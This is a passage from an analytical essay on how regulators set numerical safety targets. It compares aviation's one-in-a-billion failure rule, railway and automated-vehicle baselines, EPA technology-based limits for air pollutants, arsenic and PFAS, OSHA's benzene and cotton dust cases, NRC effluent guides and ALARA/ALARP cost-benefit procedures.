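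So the regulators wrote a rule against a worse safety record, and because they rounded the baseline down, the rule also required a modest improvement. That improvement is smaller than the tolerance in the calculations. The FAA accepts that a result up to three times the limit can count as "on the order of" one in a billion. If all 100 conditions used that tolerance, systems would cause three serious accidents per 10 million hours, more than in 1975 on Bond's figures.

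The requirement that Concorde be "no worse" than conventional airliners was hard to meet, because it had to match their safety with new and far more complicated systems while flying at twice the speed of sound.

A regulator who wants improvement can base a target on the past accident rate and apply an improvement factor. Spriggs (2017), in *A different Historical Question*, recalls how European aviation authorities did this for air traffic control. Somebody selected relevant accidents from the record and calculated a rate per flight, and somebody else applied an improvement factor. The result was 2.31 accidents per 100 million flights. Dividing by an assumed average flight of 90 minutes and rounding up gave 1.55 per 100 million hours. Spriggs, who worked for Britain's air traffic control company, no longer had the references, so this is only an engineer's recollection. If it is right, three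 significant figures were more than the improvement factor or the 90-minute assumption could justify.

### Ten conditions or a thousand

Phil Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of automated vehicles, half remembered the assumed number of failure conditions as 10 in the message that Ladkin was answering. The assumed number makes a large difference. The second column below shows each condition's share if the total for all systems stays at one in 10 million hours. The last two columns show the total if each condition's share stays at one in a billion, as in the guidance.

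| Failure conditions | Share of each, if the total is fixed | Total, if each share is 1 in a billion | Catastrophes in Lloyd and Tye's fleet at that total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million | One in 333 years |
| 100 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million | One in 33 years |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in a million | One in 3.3 years |

If an aircraft had 1,000 failure conditions, all at the limit, its systems alone would cause serious accidents at the same rate as all causes combined in the original record. Many conditions will be well below the limit, so the real total should be lower.

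The count of catastrophic conditions also depends on how an engineer describes the aircraft. Vertical observes that there are few such conditions at the level of the whole aircraft, such as an unrecoverable loss of control or the loss of all cockpit displays in cloud. One analyst could treat loss of control as a single condition with one allowance, while another could list a jammed elevator, a runaway trim motor and a failed flight computer separately, with an allowance for each. The second analysis would allow three times the risk for the same design. Certification engineers know this and work from standard lists of functions, but the figure of one in a billion does not by itself prevent this inconsistency.

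Whether a system meets a target can also depend on the unit. MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability* describes a system that is dangerous only in the first half hour of a flight, when its catastrophic failure rate is 2 in 100 million per hour. Each flight therefore carries a risk of one in 100 million. If an aircraft's flights last 10 hours, the average is one in a billion per flight hour and the system passes, but if they last two hours, the average is five in a billion and the same system fails. Averaging per flight hour is reasonable if the aim is to limit accidents per hour in the air, but a passenger boarding either aircraft faces the same risk from that system.

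### How the target compares with aviation today

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports that the world's commercial jets flew 78.3 million hours in 2025 and had three fatal accidents. The summary omits Air India Flight 171, which crashed in Ahmedabad in June, because the international body that classifies accidents had not yet categorized it. Including that crash, there were four fatal accidents, or about one per 20 million flight hours.

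If aircraft systems caused catastrophic accidents at the full rate their target allows, one in 10 million, there would be nearly eight a year at the present volume of flying. Boeing counts 31 fatal accidents from all causes in the ten years to 2025, about three a year. The actual rate from all causes is therefore roughly half what the target allows for systems alone.

Redoing the derivation with the 2025 rate shows how far the two have drifted apart:

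1 in 20 million × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in 20 billion

If the target were derived the same way from today's accident record, it would be about twenty times stricter. The FAA has left it alone because aircraft designed under the present guidance have proved acceptably safe in service. It also says the values are aids for judging one design, not goals for the accident rate, and an applicant who meets one in a billion on paper still fails if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The FAA's position has some merit. Much of the fall in accidents came from things the number does not cover, such as crew training and equipment that warns pilots of high ground, and an analyst who can't reliably tell one in a billion from three in a billion would gain little from a limit of one in 20 billion. But a manufacturer that advertised one in a billion as a demanding standard for the whole aircraft would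 be claiming too much, because the industry as a whole already does better than the overall rate from which that number was derived.

A regulator who did want to update the baseline would have to decide how many years to average. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million jet and turboprop flights in 2025. There were seven in 2024 and one in 2023. A baseline from 2023 alone would have been about eight times stricter than one from 2025, with no comparable change in how safe flying was. The trend is clearer over five-year periods. AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks* gives one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

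Oddly, a target based on the accident record is looser for parts of the aircraft that performed worse in the past. Bond found that 11 of the 34 fatal accidents in 2005 had technical or maintenance factors among their causes. That category is broader than system failures, but if systems had caused a third of the accidents in the original record instead of a tenth, regulators using the same arithmetic would have allowed systems more than three times as many accidents.

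### The railway rule: at least as good overall

French railway engineers use a rule called *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), or "at least as good overall". It requires a new transport system's overall risk to be no higher than that of any equivalent existing system. The European railway standard EN 50126 describes GAMAB alongside the rule based on children's death rates.

The phrase "taken as a whole" lets a designer accept more risk from one hazard in exchange for less from another. Suppose an old metro line has six deaths per billion journeys, four from falls onto the track and two from everything else. A driverless replacement has doors along the platform edge, which cut deaths from falls to 0.5, but other deaths rise to three because no driver is there to notice trouble. The new line passes with 3.5 deaths per billion journeys, even though deaths from other causes have risen.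 A rule requiring lower risk from every hazard would have blocked the replacement and kept the more dangerous line running.

The result still depends on whether deaths are counted per passenger or per year. If the old line carried 100 million passengers a year and the new one carries 300 million, deaths rise from 0.6 to 1.05 a year, even though the risk to each passenger falls. GAMAB normally compares like with like, so the extra passengers would not count against the new line, and some of them would otherwise have travelled by car at greater risk.

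Unlike aviation's fixed number, this baseline tightens as the industry improves, because each new line that is safer than its predecessors can become the comparison for the next one. Under European Union law's common method for assessing railway risks, the reference system must have similar functions, operate in similar conditions, have proved acceptably safe in use, and still qualify for approval today. A developer therefore can't justify a new signalling system by comparing it with an old one that would no longer be approved.

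Where no suitable reference exists, the European method allows other approaches, including an explicit estimate of the risk. Since 2015 it has specified a frequency of one in a billion per operating hour for technical failures that could lead directly to a catastrophic accident. Aviation uses the same figure, but derived it from serious accidents per flight hour. That derivation doesn't apply to trains, which have a different accident record.

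### Human drivers as the baseline

Automated vehicles have an obvious predecessor in human drivers, whose record is very long. European Union rules of 2022 for fully automated vehicles give an indicative criterion of one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on accident data for cars, trucks and buses. That is close to the rate for ordinary driving in Britain, which is about five deaths per billion vehicle miles, or about 1.2 per 10 million hours at an average of 25 miles an hour.

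Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a different standard, without a number. It requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and making British roads safer than they would be without them.

Nobody records the crash rate of careful and competent drivers. The ordinary statistics include people who are drunk, asleep or looking at a phone, and the Act's first test excludes them from the comparison, which could make a large difference. As an invented example, suppose these drivers account for 10 percent of the miles and half of the crashes. The remaining drivers then have 50 percent of the crashes in 90 percent of the miles, so their crash rate is 0.5/0.9, or 56 percent of the average. An automated car would have to crash 44 percent less often than the average driver to match them.

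To build even an average benchmark, an analyst has to count the vehicles in police-reported crashes in the areas where the automated cars operate, then divide by an estimate of the miles that people drove there. The analyst counts vehicles rather than crashes because when two human drivers collide, both cars' miles are in the total. Both figures should also cover the same kinds of vehicle and road. Including motorway miles, on which crashes are rare, would make human drivers look safer than they are on city streets.

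The biggest adjustment is for crashes that are never reported to the police. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has estimated that these make up about 32 percent of injury crashes and 60 percent of crashes that only damage property. Companies that run automated cars must report far more completely, so the human figures need correcting before the two are compared. Dividing by 0.68 raises the human rate of injury crashes by 47 percent, and dividing by 0.4 multiplies the rate of property-damage crashes by 2.5. Without the second correction, an automated car exactly as safe as a human driver would appear to have 2.5 times as many property-damage crashes. Too large a correction would make the automated car look safer than it is. Comparisons of serious injuries depend much less on this adjustment because the police hear about most of them.

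Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, published a comparison of this kind in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covers 56.7 million miles driven in four American cities with no human driver in the car. Waymo's vehicles had 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious or fatal injuries than the human benchmark, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 39 to 99 percent. An interval that wide implies that Waymo had about two such crashes where human drivers would have had about 13. The comparison counts crashes regardless of who caused them, including those in which another driver hits a Waymo car at a red light.

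A regulator should look at the lower end of the interval. A reduction of at least 39 percent is good evidence that the cars are safer than the average driver on those streets. It does not quite show that they are safer than the careful driver in the invented example, who crashes 44 percent less than average. The researchers work for the company, but they rely on public crash reports and mileage estimates that other researchers can check.

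A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re used insurance claims, which avoid the problem of missing police reports and come closer to measuring fault. Over 25.3 million miles, it found two bodily injury claims, where human drivers would have had about 26, and nine property damage claims, where they would have had about 78. Waymo's advantage was only slightly smaller against recent human-driven cars with driver-assistance features. The two benchmarks have different weaknesses but agree, so the result is hard to explain as an artefact of either.

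Neither study provides much evidence about deaths. American drivers have roughly 1.2 to 1.3 fatalities per 100 million miles, so even at the human rate, 56.7 million miles would produce about 0.7 deaths on average.

### What happens when there is no record

A target based on the record has a great practical advantage because the industry has already shown that it can be met. A manufacturer can hardly argue that one serious accident per 10 million hours from systems is impossible when earlier aircraft had about that rate. Regulators can also keep counting accidents in the same way to check whether the industry as a whole maintains the old rate. This check works far less well for one aircraft type, and it is impossible for a single failure condition at one in a billion, because no test programme could fly enough hours.

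The advantage disappears when a technology has no close predecessor. Concorde's baseline came from slower aircraft, and its own record was too short to show whether that baseline was appropriate. The fleet flew roughly a quarter of a million hours in service. At a rate of one serious accident per million hours, it would have had a 22 percent chance of at least one. It had one, near Paris in 2000, after a tyre struck debris on the runway. That record is compatible with Concorde having been as safe as other airliners or several times more dangerous.

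Automated cars are easier to compare with an existing record because they drive on the same streets as the people they replace, and crashes with minor injuries are frequent enough to compare within a few million miles. When a new technology does something that nothing did before, as with some of the harms that people fear from frontier AI, a regulator has no earlier rate to copy. The regulator can still compare it with the nearest older technology, but the target then depends on which technology is chosen. If regulators had judged the first robotaxis against taxis, private cars and city buses, they would have had three different targets for the same vehicle, with the bus setting by far the strictest one per passenger.

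## Deriving a number from the best available technology

An industry's average safety record includes its worst operators. A regulator who wants a stricter target than the average can base it on the record of the best performers or on what the best equipment could achieve. Neither method requires an estimate of how many people the remaining hazard will harm.

### The best 12 percent

From 1970, the Clean Air Act required the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set limits on hazardous air pollutants that protected health with an ample margin of safety. For a carcinogen with no known safe dose, that could mean zero emissions, which would have closed the plants. EPA mostly avoided the problem by not regulating. It set standards for only seven substances in two decades, according to Wichers, Cooke and colleagues (1992), in *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air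 Act*. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, says in an opinion published by FindLaw that another reason was uncertainty about which pollutants posed a risk to health.

In 1990 Congress listed more than 100 pollutants and told EPA to set limits by starting from the emission controls already in use. The limit for existing plants must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12 percent of the industry, and the limit for new plants must at least match the best-controlled similar plant. EPA calls this minimum the floor and sets it without considering cost. It ranks plants using data from questionnaires and other sources, and averages the best five if the industry has fewer than 30 (EPA, 2015). EPA then considers whether a stricter limit is achievable, taking cost and energy use into account. The D.C. Circuit (2013) sets out the same two steps for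 waste incinerators.

Suppose 50 plants emit a solvent that causes cancer. The best 12 percent, or six plants, emit 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7 grams per tonne of product. The others emit between 8 and 90.

existing plants: (2 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 7) ÷ 6 = 4 grams per tonne

new plants: 2 grams per tonne

Forty-six of the 50 plants exceed 4 grams, including two of the six that EPA used to calculate that figure. The figure also depends on which plants EPA has emissions data for, because the law counts only those. If EPA had data on 25 of the 50, it would average the best three of the 25.

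EPA once read the requirement more loosely. It identified the control equipment used by the median plant among the best performers, then set the floor at the emissions of the worst plant using that equipment. If the median plant in the example has a carbon filter, and the worst plant with a carbon filter emits 15 grams, the floor becomes 15. The D.C. Circuit rejected this approach for hazardous waste combustors in 2001 and addressed it again in a later case on brick kilns (reproduced on Justia). Congress had required the floor to reflect what the best plants achieve, and emissions from a plant that maintains its filter badly are poor evidence of that.

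A dispute about measurement has proved harder to settle. Emissions vary from day to day, and a plant that averages 4 grams will exceed 4 about half the time. EPA therefore adds an allowance, which it calculates with a formula for the highest result that a plant performing equally well is likely to produce:

limit = average + t × s × √(1/n + 1/3)

Here n is the number of test runs, s is their standard deviation, and t is a multiplier that gives 99 percent confidence that a future test of three runs will pass. The multiplier is much larger when there are few data. Suppose each plant in the example has three test runs, which vary with a standard deviation of 1 gram:

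existing plants (18 runs): 4 + 2.57 × 1.88 × 0.62 = 7.0 grams

new plants (3 runs): 2 + 6.97 × 1 × 0.82 = 7.7 grams

The allowance nearly doubles the limit for existing plants, and a new plant may now emit more than an old one. NACAA (2012), the association of state and local air agencies, found the same reversal in EPA's proposed limits for industrial boilers. In most subcategories, the floor for new boilers, based on the single best boiler, was looser than the floor for existing boilers, based on the top 12 percent. NACAA thought EPA had the averages right to within a few percent and blamed the allowance for variability. Some allowance is necessary, because without one the best plants would break the law on ordinary days. But the size of EPA's allowance reflects both how much emissions vary and how few tests EPA had.

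None of these figures depends on who lives nearby, so a plant emitting 7 grams complies whether it is in a desert or beside a school. The 1990 law therefore requires EPA to examine the remaining risk within eight years of setting the limit. If the most exposed person still has a lifetime cancer risk above one in a million, EPA must decide whether to tighten the limit. It generally treats a risk of about 100 in a million as the most it can accept, whatever the cost of reducing it. Below that, it considers cost when deciding how much further to reduce the risk.

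If the highest risk around any of the 50 plants were 200 in a million, EPA would have to cut the limit from 7 grams to about 3.5. If it were 40 in a million, EPA could keep the limit at 7. EPA has found the remaining risk acceptable in most of its reviews. A lifetime risk of 100 in a million, spread over 70 years, is about 1.4 in a million a year. The NRC's objective for fatal cancer near reactors is 2 in a million a year. The two agencies arrived at similar numbers from opposite starting points, although EPA counts all cancers and the NRC counts only fatal ones.

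Starting with technology ended a deadlock at EPA by letting it set limits for dozens of industries without first proving how dangerous each pollutant was. The later review could catch cases where good equipment was not enough. The drawback is that the limit depends on what an industry has already installed. If none of the 50 plants had installed a filter, the floor would be many times higher, and EPA would have to justify anything stricter on grounds that include cost. Owners may also have less reason to improve a plant's record, because doing so can tighten the rule for everyone. This is known as the ratchet effect.

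### Arsenic: a goal of zero and a limit of ten

The Safe Drinking Water Act requires two numbers for each contaminant. The first is an unenforceable health goal, set at a level where EPA expects no harm. The second is an enforceable limit, which EPA must set as close to the goal as is feasible. Feasibility includes cost, which EPA has traditionally judged by what large water systems can afford. Since 1996, EPA has also been allowed to set a looser limit if the benefits of the feasible one would not justify the costs.

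EPA's old limit for arsenic, issued in 1975, was 50 parts per billion (ppb). The Congressional Research Service (2001) reports that in 1999 the National Academy of Sciences advised EPA to tighten it as soon as possible. Arsenic causes cancer, and EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations; Arsenic and Clarifications to Compliance* (2001) sets the health goal at zero. The feasible level was 3 ppb, about the lowest concentration that laboratories could measure reliably and that treatment plants could reach. EPA proposed a limit of 5 ppb in June 2000 but chose 10 ppb in January 2001.

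It gave cost as the reason. EPA believed that 10 ppb would reduce health risks as far as the benefits could justify, as WaterWorld's *Arsenic Rule to Cost Water Systems Millions* reports. Its economic analysis compared four limits:

| Limit | Cost per year | Value of cancers prevented per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 ppb | $698 million | $214–491 million |
| 5 ppb | $415 million | $191–356 million |
| 10 ppb | $180 million | $140–198 million |
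| 20 ppb | $67 million | $66–75 million |

Lowering the limit from 20 ppb to 10 would cost another $113 million a year and bring another $74–123 million in benefits, so it was roughly worth doing. Lowering it from 10 to 5 would cost another $235 million for at most $158 million in added benefits, so on these figures 10 ppb was a reasonable place to stop.

The figures left out illnesses that EPA could not quantify, and they depended on an estimate of arsenic's danger that soon changed. A new administration had postponed the rule, and in July 2001 it asked for comment on limits of 3, 5, 10 and 20 ppb. While EPA was considering the replies, an Academy panel reported that arsenic was more dangerous than the agency had assumed. The panel estimated that the lifetime cancer risk at 10 ppb was above one in 1,000, which is ten times the highest risk that EPA generally accepts from air pollution. EPA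 kept the limit at 10 in October 2001, although the new evidence was a reason to lower it and the cost was a reason to raise it.

Small towns were the main reason the costs were so high. A treatment plant has fixed costs, and a village might have only 100 households to share them. A level that a big city could reach for a few dollars per household might cost hundreds of dollars per household in a village, so what counted as "feasible" depended on the size of the town.

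### PFOA and PFOS: the smallest amount a laboratory can measure

PFOA and PFOS are PFAS, a family of long-lasting synthetic chemicals that manufacturers have used in stain repellents and firefighting foam. EPA's *PFAS National Primary Drinking Water Regulation* (2024) sets a health goal of zero for each and a limit of 4 parts per trillion (ppt), about 1/2,500 of the limit for arsenic.

The 4 ppt limit is the "practical quantitation level", which JD Supra defines as the lowest concentration that laboratories can measure with high certainty. Morgan Lewis' *EPA Finalizes New Enforceable National Drinking Water Regulation* (2024), a law firm's summary, also equates the limit with this level. Better instruments can detect smaller amounts, but different laboratories would disagree about how much was there, so EPA could not fairly enforce a lower limit. Because 4 ppt is based on what laboratories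 can measure reliably, there is no reason to think that lower concentrations are harmless.

A limit set this low affects how EPA calculates compliance. A water system must keep its average over a year at or below 4 ppt, but the agency counts any result under 4 as zero. Suppose four quarterly samples contain 3.9, 3.9, 3.9 and 7 ppt. Their true average is about 4.7, above the limit, but the official average is 7 ÷ 4, or 1.75, so the system passes.

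For PFOA and PFOS, EPA did not use its power to relax the limit on grounds of cost, although it had done so for arsenic, setting that limit at three times the feasible level. It estimated the whole PFOA and PFOS rule's quantified benefits at $1,549.40 million a year and its costs at $1,548.64 million. The gap is about a twentieth of one percent, far smaller than the error in either figure. EPA acknowledged that leaving some of the chemicals out of its national cost estimate had lowered it by around 5 percent, enough to reverse the result. It justified the rule by adding health benefits it couldn't quantify, such as effects on the immune system. That may well be right, but it means the decision did not follow from the quantified costs and benefits alone.

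Other limits in the same rule are based on an estimate of safe exposure. For three other PFAS (PFHxS, PFNA and GenX), EPA set both the goal and the limit at 10 ppt because it judged that lifelong exposure at that level would do no harm and that water systems could reach it. Mixtures must also pass a test in which each chemical's concentration is divided by its safe level and the results add up to no more than 1. Water with 6 ppt of PFHxS and 5 ppt of PFNA meets both individual limits but fails the mixture test, since 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1.

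In May 2026 EPA proposed to withdraw the three individual limits and the mixture test. It would keep the 4 ppt limits for PFOA and PFOS but allow more time to meet them. The current deadline is 26 April 2029, and EPA's *Proposed PFOA and PFOS Compliance Extension Rule* (2026) would let water systems ask for two more years. Systems above 12 ppt would have to reduce their levels to qualify, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Plan Would Revoke Limits on Four PFAS in Drinking Water*. Neither proposal was final on 21 November 2026 (Jones, *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards*, 2026), so the 2024 requirements remained in place.

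Water utilities and industry groups have also challenged the rule in court. The D.C. Circuit refused in January 2026 to strike down the limits that EPA no longer wanted, and it heard the full case on 18 September. Much of the argument concerned procedure. EPA had decided to regulate the additional chemicals and proposed their limits at the same time, which its lawyers now concede was the wrong order. In *D.C. Court Hears Arguments on PFAS Drinking Water Limits*, published in the National Law Review, a law firm expects the court to uphold the limits for PFOA and PFOS and thinks the others may fall. If it is right, the number based on laboratory precision will outlast those based on a judgement of safe exposure, for reasons largely unrelated to how EPA chose the numbers.

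### Benzene and cotton dust

For workplace chemicals, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to ensure, "to the extent feasible", that no employee suffers material harm to health, even after a working lifetime of exposure. Two Supreme Court decisions determined what the duty to protect health and the feasibility condition each require of OSHA.

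In 1978 OSHA cut the limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1. Its policy was that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe, so the limit should be the lowest feasible one. It had not estimated how many workers would fall ill at 10 ppm. In 1980 a divided Supreme Court struck down the new limit. The leading opinion held that "safe" does not mean free of risk, and that OSHA must show that the existing exposure poses a significant risk before tightening the limit. The opinion gave as examples a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from drinking chlorinated water, which would clearly not be significant, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour, which might well be.

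Those examples differ by a factor of a million, and the justices left OSHA to set the threshold. The agency has since treated a risk of one in 1,000 over a 45-year working life as significant. Britain's HSE also uses one in 1,000 as its upper limit for workers, but per year. Over 45 years that is about 45 in 1,000, so the British limit is about 45 times looser than the American threshold.

OSHA then did the calculation and returned to 1 ppm in 1987. It estimated that a working lifetime at 10 ppm would cause 95 leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, and that 1 ppm would cause 10. The remaining risk was ten times what OSHA considers significant, but the agency judged that employers could not feasibly go lower. The National Academies' *Commentary on Representative Safety Goals and Approaches* gives the usual range of OSHA's goals as one expected effect per 10,000 to one million people exposed.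 The risk at the benzene limit is 100 times the highest risk in that range. OSHA may begin to regulate when a risk is significant, but feasibility can prevent it from reducing that risk to a small one.

The cotton dust case of 1981 concerned what "feasible" means. Dust in textile mills causes byssinosis, or brown lung, and OSHA had set a limit of 200 micrograms per cubic metre for yarn making. The industry argued that OSHA should have shown that the benefits justified the costs. The Court held instead that "feasible" means capable of being done, and that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits when it put workers' health above every consideration except those that made protection unachievable. An expensive limit can therefore be feasible, as long as the industry as a whole can meet it and stay in business.

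OSHA had considered a limit of 100 micrograms and rejected it as beyond the mills' technical ability. At 200, it expected roughly 13 percent of yarn workers to develop at least mild byssinosis. Complying later cost the mills much less than OSHA had forecast, largely because they were replacing old machines with faster ones that also gave off less dust. This suggests that judging feasibility by the equipment already in the mills was too pessimistic, though it doesn't prove that 100 would have been possible.

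Under these decisions, "feasible" means something different from what it means in drinking-water law. If OSHA had regulated arsenic in tap water under its own statute, it could not have moved from 3 ppb to 10 ppb merely because preventing the extra cancers was worth less than the extra treatment cost. It would have needed to show that the water industry could not get below 10 ppb.

### What a reactor's filters can remove

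For the small amounts of radioactive material that reactors release in normal operation, nuclear regulators based their numbers on available technology. In 1975 the NRC issued numerical guides for designing the equipment that treats these releases. Under the guides, the most exposed neighbour should receive no more than 0.003 rem a year from one reactor's liquid releases and no more than 0.005 rem from its gases. The guide for gases was one percent of the legal limit for the public, which was then 0.5 rem a year.

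The NRC based these figures on what a plant with good treatment systems could achieve, not on a level of harm, and stated that they were not radiation protection standards. For instance, charcoal beds delay radioactive gases while they decay. Xenon-133 loses half its radioactivity every 5.2 days, so a 30-day delay reduces it by a factor of about 50 and a 60-day delay by a factor of about 2,800. Krypton-85 has a half-life of nearly 11 years, so it passes through almost unchanged. Engineers can calculate a bed's performance from such figures, and the NRC could see that beds of a practical size brought doses down to a few thousandths of a rem.

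The guides come with a cost test, which requires designers to add any further proven equipment that reduces the total dose to people within 50 miles for less than $1,000 per person-rem. A person-rem is one rem received by one person, or the same dose divided among several. If a second charcoal bed cost $40,000 a year and prevented 10 person-rem a year, it would cost $4,000 per person-rem, and the owner could leave it out.

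A plant that exceeds a guide has not broken a limit. If releases in one quarter exceed half the annual figure, the operator must find the cause, plan a correction and report to the NRC. This milder consequence suits a number based on normal performance, because exceeding it is a sign of poorly working equipment rather than of injury to anyone.

The guides are part of the duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. In 2026 the NRC proposed dropping that duty and revising the threshold for these releases. The revised threshold is meant to leave an ample margin below the public dose limit while reducing the burden on operators. It would be based more on the legal limit than on what filters can do.

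### Numbers that no existing car could meet

All of these limits start from equipment that somebody already has. In 1970 Congress instead based limits for cars on estimates of how much cleaner the air in the most polluted cities had to become. Manufacturers had to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by 90 percent from the level of 1970 models by 1975, and nitrogen oxides by 90 percent from that of 1971 models by 1976. No car on sale came close to meeting these limits, and the law's sponsors said openly that Congress should decide what health required and leave the industry to find a way to achieve it.

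The law allowed EPA to grant a one-year delay, and the manufacturers asked for it. General Motors warned in 1972 that having to put catalytic converters on all its 1975 models could halt production. EPA refused the delay, but in 1973 the D.C. Circuit told it to reconsider, partly because a mistaken refusal could do great damage to the economy. EPA then gave the industry the extra year and set interim limits. Congress postponed the final limits again in 1974, during the oil crisis, and EPA postponed them in 1975 because it was concerned that converters would emit sulphuric acid. In 1977 Congress rewrote the timetable and relaxed the limit for nitrogen oxides.

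| Pollutant | Limit under the 1970 law | Original model year | Model year it took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 grams per mile | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 grams per mile | 1975 | 1981, with waivers for some cars |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 grams per mile | 1976 | 1994, after a limit of 1.0 from 1981 |

Carmakers missed all three of the law's deadlines. Yet the interim limits were strict enough that most new American cars, including those from General Motors, had catalytic converters in 1975. Within about a decade of the law, new cars met the original limits for two of the three pollutants. A rule based on the best 12 percent of 1970 models could not have produced that result, because none of those models had a converter and their average emissions would have been only somewhat below the average for all models.

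The penalty was also a major reason for the delays. A manufacturer could be fined up to $10,000 for every car that failed, several times the price of a typical model. The government could hardly impose that on the whole industry without shutting it down, and the companies knew it. When a regulator cannot realistically enforce a deadline, companies can negotiate over it, particularly if all the large ones miss it together. Honda weakened the case for delay by building a small engine that met the 1975 limits without a converter, but it had not shown that the design would work in the large cars that the Detroit companies mostly sold.

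The limits took effect later where more of the technology was missing. Engineers already knew how to make a catalyst burn off carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons. The main obstacle was that the lead in petrol ruined the catalyst, so EPA required filling stations to stock unleaded petrol from July 1974. Nitrogen oxides were a harder problem. Burning off the first two pollutants takes oxygen, but nitrogen oxides break down best when there is little of it. One catalyst can do both only if the engine keeps the mixture of air and fuel within a very narrow range. That required an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and an electronic control to correct the mixture continuously, and neither was ready for mass production in 1970, when Congress demanded the same 90 percent cut for all three pollutants.

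## Deciding how far below the limit to go

An operator who meets a limit can often reduce the risk further, sometimes for little money. ALARA, the American duty to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, and ALARP, its British counterpart for risks of all kinds, require operators to look for such reductions and make the reasonable ones. Neither duty sets a fixed number, so an inspector can instead check whether the operator followed a procedure and had a good reason for stopping where it did.

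### The procedure

UKOPA (2006), the association of British pipeline operators, describes the steps. The operator first proposes practicable measures, then estimates how much each would reduce the risk and what it would cost. Next, the operator chooses a money value for the harm averted, and a factor by which the cost may exceed that value before the measure is not worth taking. The result informs the decision, and the operator records the reason for going no further. UKOPA notes that the simplest assumption is that a measure removes the risk entirely. This overstates the benefit, so it is useful for a first screening, since a measure that fails even on this assumption needs no better estimate.

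ALARA planning at a reactor follows much the same order. In this invented example, a maintenance job would give the workers 15 person-rem, and the planner lists three measures to reduce that dose. Each estimate of the dose saved assumes the measures above it in the table are already in place, because a shield saves less dose once a rehearsed crew is working faster. Each estimate also subtracts the dose workers receive while installing the measure.

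| Measure | Cost | Dose averted | Cost per person-rem averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal on a full-size model | $6,000 | 3 person-rem | $2,000 |
| Steel shield | $40,000 | 4 person-rem | $10,000 |
| Remote-controlled tool | $150,000 | 5 person-rem | $30,000 |

The NRC currently values each person-rem averted at $5,200. The shield would avert 4 person-rem, worth $20,800, which is about half of what it costs. An operator who compares costs directly with benefits would pay for the rehearsal and stop there, leaving 12 person-rem.

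Suppose a second operator must bear costs of up to three times the benefit, a factor that British regulators have used for risks to workers. This operator must spend up to $62,400 to avert 4 person-rem, so the shield passes. The tool still fails because it costs more than $78,000, three times its benefit. The operator therefore stops at 8 person-rem. Both operators followed the procedure properly, but the second crew receives a third less radiation because of the choice of factor.

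### From "practicable" to "optimization"

The British test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949 after a fall in an underground roadway killed a miner. In the passage that HSE quotes, the judge described a computation in which the owner weighs the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner meets the duty only by showing a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. The judge added that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". Under another passage from the case, quoted in UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020), cost carries less weight as the risk grows.

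Radiation specialists reached a similar position by changing their wording. The NRC traces the American duty to the ICRP's 1959 recommendations, which advised keeping doses "as low as practicable". The ICRP later changed this to "as low as is reasonably achievable", and now uses the term "optimization". Under the older phrases, a dose could hardly be too low, whereas an optimum can be missed in either direction, whether by spending a million dollars to avert one person-rem or by refusing to spend a hundred dollars to avert the same dose.

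American regulations still use the middle version. They define ALARA as making every reasonable effort to keep exposure as far below the limits as is practical, given the state of technology and the cost of improvements in relation to their benefits. This wording can be read strictly or leniently, depending on whether the reader stresses "every" or "reasonable".

### How gross is gross?

The courts have never said how large a disproportion has to be. UKOPA (2025) notes that they give no authoritative guidance on which factors to consider, and HSE has no formula for the size of the disproportion either. HSE's nuclear inspectors started from the figures that HSE gave the inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. Costs could be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice the benefits for low risks to the public, and ten times for high ones. UKOPA says the multiple is rarely more than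 about 30. The double-walled tanks at the hypothetical chlorine plant would cost 50 times what they are worth, so the plant would not have to install them under any of these figures.

Because the British factor rises with the risk, the operator must do more to protect a person who already bears a lot of it. Under the linear no-threshold model, a rem adds the same risk of cancer whoever receives it, so a plain comparison of costs and benefits would justify spending as much to protect a lightly exposed clerk from a rem as a heavily exposed welder. The factor also allows for error in the estimates, although a regulator who wanted only that could ask for better estimates.

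The disproportion factor means little without the money value it multiplies. A regulator who values a prevented death at $3 million and requires safety measures costing up to three times their benefit would require the same measures as one who uses $9 million and a factor of one. A company that advertises a disproportion factor of three should therefore also state the value it places on a prevented death.

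The two countries differ more in who has to prove the case. In Britain the owner must show that a measure's cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, so doubtful cases favour the measure. When the NRC wants to order a change at an existing American plant, its staff must show that the change would substantially increase protection and that the increase justifies the cost, so doubtful cases favour leaving the plant as it is. American practice does use something like a disproportion factor when an owner applies to renew a plant's licence, but only to decide what needs more analysis. The NRC looks again at any improvement against severe accidents whose estimated cost is within a factor of two to five of its benefit. The shield in the example costs 1.9 times its benefit, so by that standard it would be too close to dismiss on a first estimate.

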